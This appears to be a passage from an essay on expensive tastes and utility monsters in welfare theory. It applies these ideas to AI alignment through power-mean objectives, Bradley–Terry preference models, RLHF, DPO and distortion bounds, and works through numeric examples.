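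A person can also choose a taste without choosing its cost. In an example from Knight, Steve and Harry have £10 each. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from a £2 hamburger, so he can have 50 units. Steve gets 1 unit from a hamburger and 10 from a steak, which costs £10, so he can have only 10. Steve cultivated his taste deliberately, but steaks cost £2 at the time and he couldn't have foreseen the rise. Knight reports that Cohen later clarified that a claim depends on responsibility for the expense, so Steve may have one even though he chose his taste.

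Dworkin replied that the distinction between chosen and unchosen tastes disappears when we look at why people choose their tastes. Louis cultivated his palate because he wanted a more refined life, and he didn't choose to want that. If we should compensate people for unchosen tastes, we should compensate Louis too. As Knight quotes him, Dworkin concluded that Cohen's ideal is "equality of welfare under a different name".

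This reply seems too strong. It assumes that we are responsible for a choice only if we also chose the desire behind it, and by that standard nobody is responsible for anything. A gambler who loses his savings didn't choose to enjoy risk, but most of us would still distinguish him from someone who loses the same amount in an earthquake. Even if Dworkin were right about choice, the two principles would still differ, though they would recommend the same payments. Equality of welfare would pay Louis even if he were fully responsible for his taste, while Cohen's original principle would pay him only if he weren't. Knight notes that Cohen insisted on this difference.

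Cohen later revised his position in a way that made it harder to defend. In a 2004 essay that Knight examines, he argued that it's unreasonable to expect people to give up tastes that reflect their judgments about what is valuable, even if they chose those tastes. He would still deny compensation for chosen tastes that involve no such judgment, and he gave his own liking for Diet Coke as an example of a taste without one. Knight objects that hardly any chosen tastes fit that description. Someone who deliberately learns to like Diet Coke presumably sees some value in doing so, and someone who tries it out of curiosity thinks that curiosity is worth satisfying. So the revised view would require compensation for almost all tastes, including Louis's taste for claret.

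Knight suggests keeping the original principle and accepting that strong value judgments may reduce a person's responsibility. This allows for differences of degree, since going against one's judgment is a heavy burden for some people and a very light one for others. However, it requires an account of responsibility that philosophers have not agreed on.

### Theories that don't equalize welfare

Theories that equalize something other than welfare face cases similar to Louis's. If we equalized abilities, for example, somebody who recklessly ruined his own health would need more resources than other people to restore his abilities. Other people would then have less because of his choice, just as they would because of Louis's. Cohen sees no moral difference between irresponsibly acquiring an expensive taste and irresponsibly losing a valuable resource.

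Dworkin's theory has the same difficulty with cravings. He treats a craving that someone wishes they didn't have as a handicap, so equality of resources can compensate for it. Cohen imagines a person who craves an unusual sort of music because he cultivated the interest against a wise teacher's warning. Cohen suspects that Dworkin would be less sympathetic to this person, which suggests that the case for compensation depended on the lack of choice.

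If these theories can avoid the problem by making an exception for people who are responsible for their own disadvantage, a theory of equal welfare can do the same. Expensive tastes are therefore a weak reason to abandon welfare as such, but a better reason to reject any rule that ignores how people came to need more, such as a power mean of utilities.

### Low scorers in a shared AI system

These examples are about income and social institutions, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The closest match to a person with expensive tastes is a group that scores almost every response low and whose scores barely rise even when developers make other people much less satisfied to please it. A group with low scores doesn't have expensive tastes if a small change would raise its scores by 50 points without making anyone else less satisfied.

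Suppose two equally large groups rate short and long answers from 0 to 100. The strict group gives short answers 20 and long ones 22, while the other group gives them 80 and 50. Short answers have the higher average, 50 to 36, but long answers have the higher minimum, 22 to 20. Choosing by the minimum instead of the average gains the strict group 2 points and loses the other group 30. If the strict group's scores are lower only because it uses the scale 40 points lower than the other group, its corrected scores are 60 and 62, and short answers also have the higher minimum, 60 to 50.

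Dworkin gives an example of this kind of strictness. Jack and Jill are about equally successful and enjoy their daily lives about equally, but Jill rates her life low because she has much higher standards for what makes a life valuable. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer resources from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs and not in how their lives are going. Similarly, a group that gives low scores because of its high standards doesn't obviously deserve more influence over the system. A group whose dialect the system often misunderstands could give identical scores, but it is more like Sen's disabled person, and its low scores are a good reason to improve the system for it.

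The analogy is weakest for experts. A doctor may give a chatbot's medical answers low scores because her training taught her to spot mistakes, so she cultivated her high standards just as Louis cultivated his palate. But her low scores are evidence of errors that could harm other users, whereas other people who are satisfied with cheaper wine are no worse off for it.

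## How the power-mean parameter shifts influence from one group to the other

Lowering p takes resources away from a utility monster and gives more to people who need more to be satisfied. The size of both effects depends on the kind of decision the system makes. Dividing a resource among people is the easiest case to solve exactly, while choosing one response for everybody is closer to how developers train a chatbot. Both cases can be calculated with small invented examples, although these can't show how often real people differ this much.

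### Dividing a resource

Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget, such as hours of engineering work, among ten people. Person i gets a share x_i and a utility of a_i times x_i, where a_i is the person's conversion rate. According to *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), utility tends to rise in a straight line like this when it stands for financial benefits or costs. For any p below 1, the best division follows in four steps:

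1. Maximizing the power mean is the same as maximizing 1/p times the sum of (a_i·x_i)^p. The factor 1/p ensures that a higher total is better even when p is negative.
2. A little more resource for person i raises this total at a rate of a_i^p · x_i^(p−1).
3. At the best division, the rate is the same for everybody. Otherwise, moving some resource from a person with a lower rate to a person with a higher one would raise the total.
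4. Setting the rates equal and solving for x_i gives shares proportional to a_i^(p/(1−p)).

At p = 0, logarithms take the place of powers, and the same steps give everyone an equal share.

Now suppose nine people have a conversion rate of 1 and the tenth has a rate of 10. Each of the nine counts as 1 in the formula, and the tenth counts as 10^(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the tenth person gets 10/19 of the budget, or 53%. The table also shows what happens if the tenth person's rate is 0.1, as it might be for someone with expensive tastes.

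| p | Exponent p/(1−p) | Tenth person's share if a = 10 | Tenth person's share if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | nearly 100% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 3% | 26% |
| maximin | −1 | 1% | 53% |

At p = 1 the formula no longer applies, because everything goes to the person with the highest conversion rate.

Maximizing the power mean shifts resources towards the utility monster when p is positive and away from it when p is negative. If everyone has the same share, an extra unit of resource gives the monster (a = 10) ten times as much utility as it gives anyone else. But the monster's utility is also ten times as high, so each extra unit of its utility counts 10^(p−1) times as much in the power mean. Multiplying the two factors gives 10^p, which is about 3.2 at p = 0.5, exactly 1 at p = 0, where the two effects cancel, and 0.1 at p = −1.

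*Group-Fair Online Allocation in Continuous Time* (2020) derives the same neutral point for a controller that divides a time budget among groups. With equal group weights, p = 0 gives each group the same amount of time, regardless of how much reward that time produces. Values of p between 0 and 1 balance equal time against total reward.

So an objective can be averse to inequality and still give more to the people who gain most. Only a negative p gives people with high conversion rates less than an equal share. Sanz-de-Galdeano and Terskaya (2019), in *Sibling Differences in Educational Polygenic Scores*, explain that parents can behave similarly. Even those who dislike inequality may invest more in a more able child if the other child's prospects are sufficiently harder to improve. The study measured ability in a survey of American siblings, using genetic scores that predict educational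 attainment. Among siblings who weren't twins, parents invested more in a child whose sibling had a higher score, given the child's own score, which suggests an aversion to inequality. But there was also suggestive evidence that they invested more in children with higher scores when the gap between siblings was the same. Someone with a p between 0 and 1 would have both tendencies, and earlier studies disagree about which is stronger.

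Near p = 1, small differences in conversion rates have large effects. If the tenth person's rate is 1.1 instead of 10, that person gets 21% of the budget at p = 0.9, about twice an equal share, and 99.9% at p = 0.99. Probably no one can measure utility accurately enough to be confident about a 10% difference between two people, so under a near-utilitarian objective, a measurement error could give one person almost the whole budget.

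A person's share is also a misleading guide to how well off they end up. With 100 units to divide and p = −1, the person with a = 10 gets only 3.4 units but a utility of 34, while each of the other nine gets 10.7 units and a utility of 10.7. At maximin all ten have a utility of 11. In this model, a person with a higher conversion rate never ends up worse off than someone with a lower one. When the tenth person's rate is 0.1, going from p = 0 to maximin raises that person's utility from 1 to 5.3 and lowers that of each of the other nine from 10 to 5.3.

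Wi-Fi networks have this problem with slow users. *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks* cites a finding that one user with a poor signal can easily slow everyone else down by taking up too much airtime. Suppose nine users could each receive 50 megabits per second with the channel to themselves, and a tenth user only 5. To give everyone the same speed, the network would have to spend 53% of its time on the slow user, and all ten would get 2.6 megabits per second. With p = 0, which engineers call proportional fairness, each user gets a tenth of the airtime, so the nine get 5 megabits per second and the slow user gets 0.5. The paper compares equal airtime to a firewall between users and argues that it makes economic sense when they all pay the same fee. But equal shares are optimal only when there is a single channel. With several channels, the network has to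 weight the airtime on each by a "shadow price", which reflects how valuable more time on that channel would be.

When there are several resources, a person's low conversion rate for one of them may not matter. In an example from Moulin, Ann and Bob share 10 grams each of two vitamins, X and Y, and at first both benefit equally from every gram. Then tests show that Bob gets only half as much benefit from Y. Every power mean with p below 1 gives Ann all of Y and Bob all of X, so both still have a utility of 10.

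The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, by contrast, gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. Bob's maximum has fallen from 20 to 15, so he ends up with 8.6 and Ann with 11.4, even though he had no need of Y. With only one resource, the rule gives everyone in the ten-person example a tenth of it, whatever their conversion rates. It might appeal to someone who wants equal shares without choosing a p, but its results depend on options that nobody would pick.

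### Diminishing returns

To include diminishing returns, we can set utility to a_i·x_i^b, where b is between 0 and 1 and a lower b makes returns diminish faster. The same four steps then give shares proportional to a_i^(p/(1−bp)). At p = 1 the exponent is 1/(1−b), which is no longer infinite, so the monster doesn't get everything. At maximin the exponent is −1/b.

| b | Monster's share at p = 1 (a = 10) | Share for expensive tastes at maximin (a = 0.1) |
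|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 100% | 53% |
| 3/4 | 99.9% | 71% |
| 1/2 | 92% | 92% |
| 1/4 | 71% | 99.9% |

Diminishing returns thus make the monster less of a problem for the average but make expensive tastes more of a problem for maximin. If b is 1/2, a person needs 100 times the resources to get ten times the utility, and if b is 1/4, they need 10,000 times. Under maximin, the tenth person keeps receiving resources until they have caught up with the others or the others have fallen to the same level.

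The harm to other people differs by even more than the shares do. With b = 1/4, each of the nine would have a utility of 1.78 if everybody had 10 units. Sharing with a monster at p = 1 reduces this to 1.35, a loss of 24%. Sharing with a person who has expensive tastes at maximin reduces it to 0.32, a loss of 82%, and raises the tenth person only from 0.18 to 0.32. With b = 1/2, the nine lose 70% in both cases. So whether monsters or expensive tastes are the larger problem depends on how quickly returns diminish as well as how much conversion rates differ.

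At less extreme values of p, the effect is smaller but in the same direction. With b = 1/2, the monster's share at p = 0.5 falls from 53% to 34%, and at p = −1 the share for expensive tastes rises from 26% to 34%. At p = 0.9, the monster still gets 83%.

Everyone in these examples has the same b. If people differ in how quickly their returns diminish, p = 0 no longer gives them equal shares. One of Moulin's exercises divides $100 between two people whose utilities are x^(2/3) and x^(1/3). Under the Nash objective (p = 0), shares are proportional to the exponents, so the first person, whose returns diminish more slowly, gets $67 and the second gets $33. Maximizing the average gives them about $96.50 and $3.50, and equalizing their utilities gives them about $9.50 and $90.50.

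### Weights and group size

A conversion rate multiplies a person's utility before it is raised to the power p, while a weight multiplies the result afterwards. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018) uses weights to divide the space in a user's timeline among publishers. Each publisher's share is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/(1−p), so it is proportional to the weight at p = 0 and to the square root of the weight at p = −1, and all shares are equal at maximin. A publisher with a weight of 10 among nine publishers with a weight of 1 would get 53% of the space at p = 0, 26% at p = −1 and 10% at maximin. Lowering p reduces the advantage of a higher weight but never turns it into a disadvantage. A developer who wants to give some group extra influence at every finite p should therefore apply the weight after the power.

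The number of people in a group works like a weight. Moulin's radio example shows how group size and intensity combine. If a station has n fans who each get a utility of a times its airtime, its share is proportional to (n·a^p)^(1/(1−p)). Suppose nine people with a = 1 like one station and a single person likes another:

| p | Single fan's share of airtime if a = 10 | Single fan's share of airtime if a = 0.1 |
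|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 22% | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| −1 | 9.5% | 51% |
| maximin | 9% | 91% |

The direction still reverses at p = 0, but the monster is now a problem only very close to p = 1, while expensive tastes are a much bigger problem than before. This is because nine people enjoy each hour of their station at once, so giving the single fan an hour takes an hour away from all nine. At maximin, a fan with a = 0.1 needs ten times as much airtime as the others to be equally happy, which is ten hours out of every eleven. The same would be true of an assistant that alternated between two styles of answer for everybody, if people cared only about how often they got the style they liked.

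### People who start at different levels

In the share formula, everyone starts with zero utility, so the people who gain the most also end up with the most. In practice, some people are badly off for reasons that have nothing to do with how much they would gain. In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) therefore give each person a baseline utility and a separate benefit from being selected for something like a loan or a job interview. For a given p, the best choice is to select the people who would each add the most to the sum of powers (divided by p, as before).

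For example, suppose the one available place would raise either Maria's utility from 10 to 15 or Tom's from 1 to 2. The average favours Maria because she would gain 5 and Tom would gain 1. At p = 0 only proportional changes matter, so Tom's doubling counts for more than Maria's 50% increase. The choice switches from Maria to Tom just below p = 0.25, so p = 0 isn't neutral between them.

Chen and colleagues also compare a disadvantaged group with the rest of the population under several assumptions. In one scenario, the disadvantaged group has less to gain, with benefits spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 instead of from 0.5 to 1.5. Lowering p still increases the share of the group that is selected, and when there are places for 60% or 80% of the population, a low enough p leads to the whole group being selected. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, as when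 someone gets a mortgage, can't repay it and loses their home. The group's selection rate then levels off at two thirds however low p gets, because selecting the remaining third would make them worse off.

If the worst-off person also gains the most, p makes little difference. Suppose nine people start at 100 and gain 1 per unit of resource, a tenth person starts at 10 and gains 10 per unit, and ten units are available. Maximizing the average gives the tenth person all ten units, while leximin gives them about nine and divides the rest among the others. Every p in between gives the tenth person at least 90% of the total. This person resembles Chappell's suffering monster, and a developer can't reduce their influence much by lowering p.

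Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if some are zero or negative. This can change the result, as relabelling the rating scale did earlier. If we add 10 to everyone's utility, Maria's utility now rises from 20 to 25 and Tom's from 11 to 12, so Maria wins at p = 0 as well.

### Choosing one response for everyone

A chatbot usually can't give part of an answer to each stakeholder, so developers have to choose between whole responses. Suppose nine people score response A 60 and response B 50, and a tenth person prefers B. If the tenth person scores A 100 and B 200, B has the higher average, because that person gains 100 points from B while the other nine lose 90 in total. If the tenth person instead scores A 1 and B 2, B has the higher minimum.

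We can compare the responses at other values of p by raising each score to the power p and adding the results. The response with the larger sum wins if p is positive, and the one with the smaller sum wins if p is negative, because undoing a negative power reverses the order.

| Tenth person's scores for A and B | p | Sum for A | Sum for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 640 | 650 | B |
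| 100 and 200 | 0.9 | 421.7 | 422.1 | B |
| 100 and 200 | 0.85 | 342.3 | 340.6 | A |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2 | 4.968 | 4.986 | A |
| 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 4.234 | 4.225 | B |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | 1.15 | 0.68 | B |

At p = 0.85, the sum for A is 9 × 60^0.85 + 100^0.85 = 292.2 + 50.1 = 342.3, and the sum for B is 9 × 50^0.85 + 200^0.85 = 250.2 + 90.3 = 340.6 after rounding.

At p = 0 only ratios matter. Both versions of the tenth person give B twice the score of A, while the other nine people each score A 1.2 times as high as B. Nine factors of 1.2 multiply to about 5.2, which is more than 2, so A wins in both cases. As p falls further, the person who gives A a 1 and B a 2 gains influence. From p = −0.25 downwards, that person's one-point difference at the bottom of the scale outweighs the other nine people's 10-point differences in the middle.

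A person who uses both ends of the scale can win at high and low p alike. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 100 and the tenth person gives A 1 and B 100. B then wins on the average, with a total of 550 to A's 541. At p = 0, the tenth person scores B 100 times as high as A, which outweighs the others' combined factor of 5.2 in favour of A. At maximin, B wins by 50 to 1. B wins at every p from 1 downwards, although nine people in ten prefer A, because the high score for B gives the tenth person influence when p is near 1 and the low score for A does so when p is low.

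A shorter scale would limit this power. If nine people score A 4 and B 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tenth gives A 1 and B 5, A has the higher average, with a total of 37 to B's 32. A also wins at p = 0, but B wins at p = −1. Berdoz and Wattenhofer build such limits into their model of an AI that governs a society by assuming that all utilities lie between a positive minimum and a finite maximum and that people scale their utilities to fit when they report them. The minimum also matters because, if people can give a score of zero, then at any p of zero or below, one person can veto a response by giving it zero, unless every alternative also gets a zero from somebody.

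Moulin's example of five office workers choosing among six music programmes has the same structure, but with less extreme numbers. Worker 1 gets a utility of 10 from music they like and 0 from music they don't. The utilities are 6 and 1 for workers 2 and 3, 5 and 1 for worker 4, and 3 and 0 for worker 5.

| Workers who like the programme | Utilities of workers 1 to 5 | Sum (p = 1) | Sum of square roots (p = 0.5) |
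|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10, 6, 1, 1, 0 | 18 | 7.61 |
| 1 and 3 | 10, 1, 6, 1, 0 | 18 | 7.61 |
| 1 and 4 | 10, 1, 1, 5, 0 | 17 | 7.40 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0, 6, 6, 1, 3 | 16 | 7.63 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 0, 6, 1, 5, 3 | 15 | 7.42 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0, 1, 6, 5, 3 | 15 | 7.42 |

The average is highest for a programme that only two of the five workers like, because worker 1 cares so much about the music. (Moulin's book gives the two winners a total of 16 instead of 18 and ties the third programme with the fourth, apparently because its totals leave out what people get from music they dislike. The winners are the same either way.) Once p falls below about 0.52, the programme for workers 2, 3 and 5 wins instead, and it also wins under leximin. The two lowest utilities are 0 and 1 in every programme, so leximin depends on the third-lowest, which is 3 for the programmes with three fans and 1 for those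 with two.

Here, a moderate reduction in p is enough to favour the larger group, and nobody with expensive tastes dominates the result as p falls further. This is partly luck, because Worker 5, who gets the least from music, belongs to all three of the larger groups.

### Exaggerating and understating

In the radio example, people gain by overstating their enjoyment under the sum and by understating it under the egalitarian rule. Moulin asks readers to extend this to choices between fixed options with positive utilities. There, a person can gain by multiplying all their reported utilities by a number above 1 at any positive p, or by a number below 1 at any negative p.

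A small lie can change the outcome when a decision is close. In the ten-person example, the person who scores A 100 and B 200 loses at p = 0.85 but would win by reporting 110 and 220. The person who scores A 1 and B 2 loses at p = −0.2 but would win by reporting 0.5 and 1. When a developer divides a resource, lying can gain a person even more. Someone with a true conversion rate of 1 who claims a rate of 10 gets 53% of the budget instead of 10% at p = 0.5. At p = −1, the same person could get 26% by claiming a rate of 0.1.

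The pattern doesn't always hold if some utilities are zero. In another of Moulin's examples, four people have utilities of (1, 4, 4, 0) under option A and (0, 4, 4, 2) under option B. Leximin selects B, because both options have a minimum of 0 and B has the higher second-lowest utility. If the first person claims a utility of 3 from A instead of 1, leximin switches to A, so exaggerating helps this person even though leximin is the limit as p goes to negative infinity. But if the group can alternate between the two options, the same lie hurts the first person. An honest report gets them option A two thirds of the time, and the exaggerated one gets it only 40% of the time, because someone with the claimed utility would need less of A to be as happy as the fourth person.

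Claiming to be worse off by the same amount in every outcome is a more reliable strategy. According to Moulin, it can't hurt the person who uses it at any p of 1 or below, as long as the reported utilities stay positive. It makes no difference at p = 1, because the gaps between scores stay the same, but it can change the result at lower values. Suppose the tenth person, who scores A 100 and B 200, takes 90 points off both and reports 10 and 110. B then wins at p = 0.85, by 304.6 to 299.3. B also wins at p = 0, because the tenth person now scores it 11 times as high as A instead of twice as high.

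## What pairwise comparisons reveal and hide about intensity

In the examples so far, people could change the result by reporting higher or lower scores. Annotators often can't do this in RLHF, because they only say which of two responses they prefer. Someone with a thousand times as much at stake as everybody else still makes one choice per comparison. This limits the influence of a utility monster, but also that of people with serious needs.

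### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns a person's rewards for two responses, r_A and r_B, into the chance that they choose A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the rewards for A and B are equal, a rater chooses A 50% of the time. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises this to 73%, and a gap of 10 raises it to 99.995%. Ten times the intensity therefore moves the choice rate only about twice as far from an even split (50 points rather than 23). Larger gaps make almost no further difference. Someone with a gap of 10 picks their less preferred response about once in 22,000 comparisons, and someone with a gap of 20 about once in 485 million, so we couldn't tell them apart using any realistic dataset.

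Intensity therefore enters the data only through how consistently people choose, which is an unreliable sign of how much they care. Someone who mildly dislikes emojis might reject them every time, and the formula would assign that person a large gap. A patient comparing two answers about cancer treatment has a lot at stake but may be unable to tell which is better, and the formula would treat the resulting random choice as indifference.

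Many developers discard even the information about how consistently raters prefer one response to another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model. A 51–49 split then looks the same as a unanimous choice.

### Nine people against one

Suppose nine people prefer A by 0.2 and a tenth prefers B by 2. The nine gaps add up to 1.8, which is less than 2, so B has the higher average utility. But each of the nine chooses A 55.0% of the time and the tenth chooses A 11.9% of the time, so A wins 50.7% of the pooled choices. A reward model trained on those choices would rank A above B.

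The table shows what happens as the tenth person's preference gets stronger or weaker.

| Tenth person's preference for B | Higher average utility | Share of pooled choices for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, by 0.08 | 52.2% |
| 2 | B, by 0.02 | 50.7% |
| 3 | B, by 0.12 | 49.96% |
| 10 | B, by 0.82 | 49.5% |
| 100 | B, by 9.82 | 49.5% |

The tenth person can still win, but must prefer B by about 2.9 instead of 1.8. Above 10, a stronger preference has no visible effect, because the tenth person already chooses B practically every time. If the nine preferred A by 0.23 instead of 0.2, A would win the pooled vote however strongly the tenth person preferred B, whereas B would still win on an average of the true utilities if that preference were strong enough.

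How far pooled choices depart from the average also depends on the overall size of the gaps. If we divide all ten gaps by 10, B narrowly wins the pooled vote, in agreement with the average. If we multiply them all by 10, A gets 79%. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so pooling choices when the gaps are small is much like averaging utilities. The curve levels off far from zero, so when the gaps are large, pooling comes close to counting how many people prefer each option.

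### Pooled choices as a Borda count

With more than two responses, pooled preference learning acts like the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many people's pooled choices ranks responses in this order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Training adjusts each response's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, matches the observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the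 underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results.

Real reward models are less flexible because the same parameters determine the scores of many responses. Halpern and colleagues describe another theorem, which shows that a simple linear reward model can learn to rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count discards intensity in a model where people always choose the response they like better. Each person's utility for a response counts only as a percentile, the share of alternatives that this person ranks below it. Multiplying a utility monster's utilities by 100 therefore leaves the Borda count unchanged. A favourite response worth a million units to one person counts the same as a favourite worth one unit to another, because both are in the top percentile.

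Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2 units but loses the pooled vote four to one.

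Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses the same way as average utility if people's departures from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, apart from some unusual distributions. These conditions may roughly hold for random mistakes, but they don't hold in the Pell Grant case, where opinions differ far more about one kind of answer than about others.

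Although people can't exaggerate intensity in a comparison, they can lie about their order of preference. Suppose three people prefer response A to B to C, and four prefer B to A to C. If we give a response one point each time somebody ranks it above another, B wins by 11 points to 10. If two of A's supporters pretend to like C better than B, B loses two points and A wins. So comparisons replace the incentive to inflate scores with an incentive to rank a favorite's main rival last.

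### Populations that look the same

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. In the nine-against-one case, A wins 50.7% of choices. A different population, in which all ten people prefer A by 0.027, would produce the same percentage. B has the higher average utility in the first population and A in the second, so no method that uses only the pooled choices can identify the better option in both.

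This is an instance of a general theorem. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that if there are at least two responses and two types of user, anonymous comparisons can't reveal how the responses rank by average reward, whatever continuous model describes how people choose. They conclude that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, doesn't generally maximize the average reward across user types.

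One of their examples concerns summaries of different lengths. The three types of user are equally common.

| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO favours them because they win 50.3% of comparisons against either long or short summaries. The two strong preferences for long or short summaries get little more weight than the weak preferences for medium ones.

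The ranking also depends on which responses the developer includes in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user disagree about two responses, and a third response has the lowest average reward. When the third response's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, DPO's ranking of the first two reverses, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A stakeholder could therefore lose influence because of which responses they were asked to compare.

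Shirali and colleagues found similar disagreement in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it only second or third, while the average reward put "not at all likely" first. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the researchers had to infer each group's rewards from how many of its members gave each answer.

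Rules that favour the worst-off need even more information than the average does. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The geometric mean (the Nash objective) or the minimum (maximin) might favour a third response in the split population but not in the indifferent one. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of rewards plus a constant ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. This excludes the Nash and maximin objectives, unless the developer chooses a zero point for each person on other grounds.

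Comparisons can at least reveal disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number. They used real comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers pooled the two. The drop shows that the annotators were applying different standards, but not which standard matters more to the people affected.

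### How much welfare pooling can lose

No method can always find the response with the highest average utility, but we can measure how much average utility a method might lose. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people could end up with a fifth of the achievable average utility.

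Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying each gap by a number β. A higher β means more consistent choices. If each person makes one comparison, they prove, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5.0 at β = 10. Larger losses are possible when people choose more consistently, because a weak preference becomes harder to distinguish from a strong one.

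Nash learning from human feedback achieves this lower bound. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. (The name refers to the game's Nash equilibrium, not to the Nash objective, p = 0.) When β is large, standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, roughly twice that of Nash learning. If the language model must also stay close to a reference version, as it usually must, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β.

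Oko, Ulichney and colleagues dispute this last result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned rewards can be, and in their title they call it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

These theorems all concern worst cases, so they show what could go wrong in a population designed to cause trouble, not what usually happens. They also assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1. To fit a monster with a range of 100 onto that scale, we'd have to divide everyone's utilities by 100 and multiply β by 100 to describe the same choices. If β was 1 before, the lower bound rises from 1.08 to 50, so even the best method can offer only a very weak guarantee once the population may include a monster.

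### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which the loss in average utility has no limit. Suppose 70% of people prefer an option by 1 unit and 30% oppose it by M units. At M = 100, the option lowers average utility by 29.3 units but still wins 51% of pooled choices. It also wins 51% at any larger M.

The paper explains this by showing that, for linear utilities and normally distributed data, RLHF estimates a weighted average of people's preferences. People with strong preferences get less weight because their choices are more predictable. Their weight falls at about the same rate as their preferences grow, so their influence on the average levels off, as in the nine-against-one case. The paper therefore overstates the problem when it says that the people who care most strongly are ignored in the limit.

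The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, only minimizes the number of choices that its ranking gets wrong. Standard training instead fits the size of each majority, so a 90–10 split produces a larger reward gap than a 60–40 split. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response with the higher average utility also wins most of the choices, so the sign estimator recovers the correct ranking, while standard RLHF can still fail to.

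A utility monster clearly violates symmetry, as does a small group with an urgent need. In the nine-against-one case, the sign estimator would make the same mistake as RLHF and rank A first, because A wins 50.7% of choices. The estimator corrects a distortion among people whose differences balance out, but it can't restore the influence of a few people whose stakes are much larger than everyone else's.

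The sign estimator did better than standard RLHF in a simulation that didn't assume symmetry and used "digital twins", which are simulated people calibrated to real users. It reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and its rankings disagreed with the population's true preferences 8% of the time instead of 12%. That is a useful improvement, although 41° is still a large error.

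### Different responses for different groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users can give them different responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method that learns from one comparison per person and adapts its responses to the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or people with children. The groups may overlap. As the number of comparisons grows, the best possible distortion bound for a whole population holds for every group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

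The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They simulated one pairwise comparison per person, in which the coffee with the higher rating won, and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training. They recorded the distortion of whichever group fared worst among six overlapping groups, one of which was everybody.

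| Method | Average distortion of the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Serving the four coffees at random | 1.12 |
| Same method without group information | 1.25 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 |

With the groupwise method, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given the worst-off group about 8% more welfare than it got, compared with 28% for Nash learning. Both methods that ignored groups did worse on this measure than serving coffee at random, because they raised welfare in the population as a whole but lowered it in several of the groups. When the researchers made the simulated choices less consistent (β = 4), the groupwise method still did better than Nash learning (1.09 compared with 1.27).

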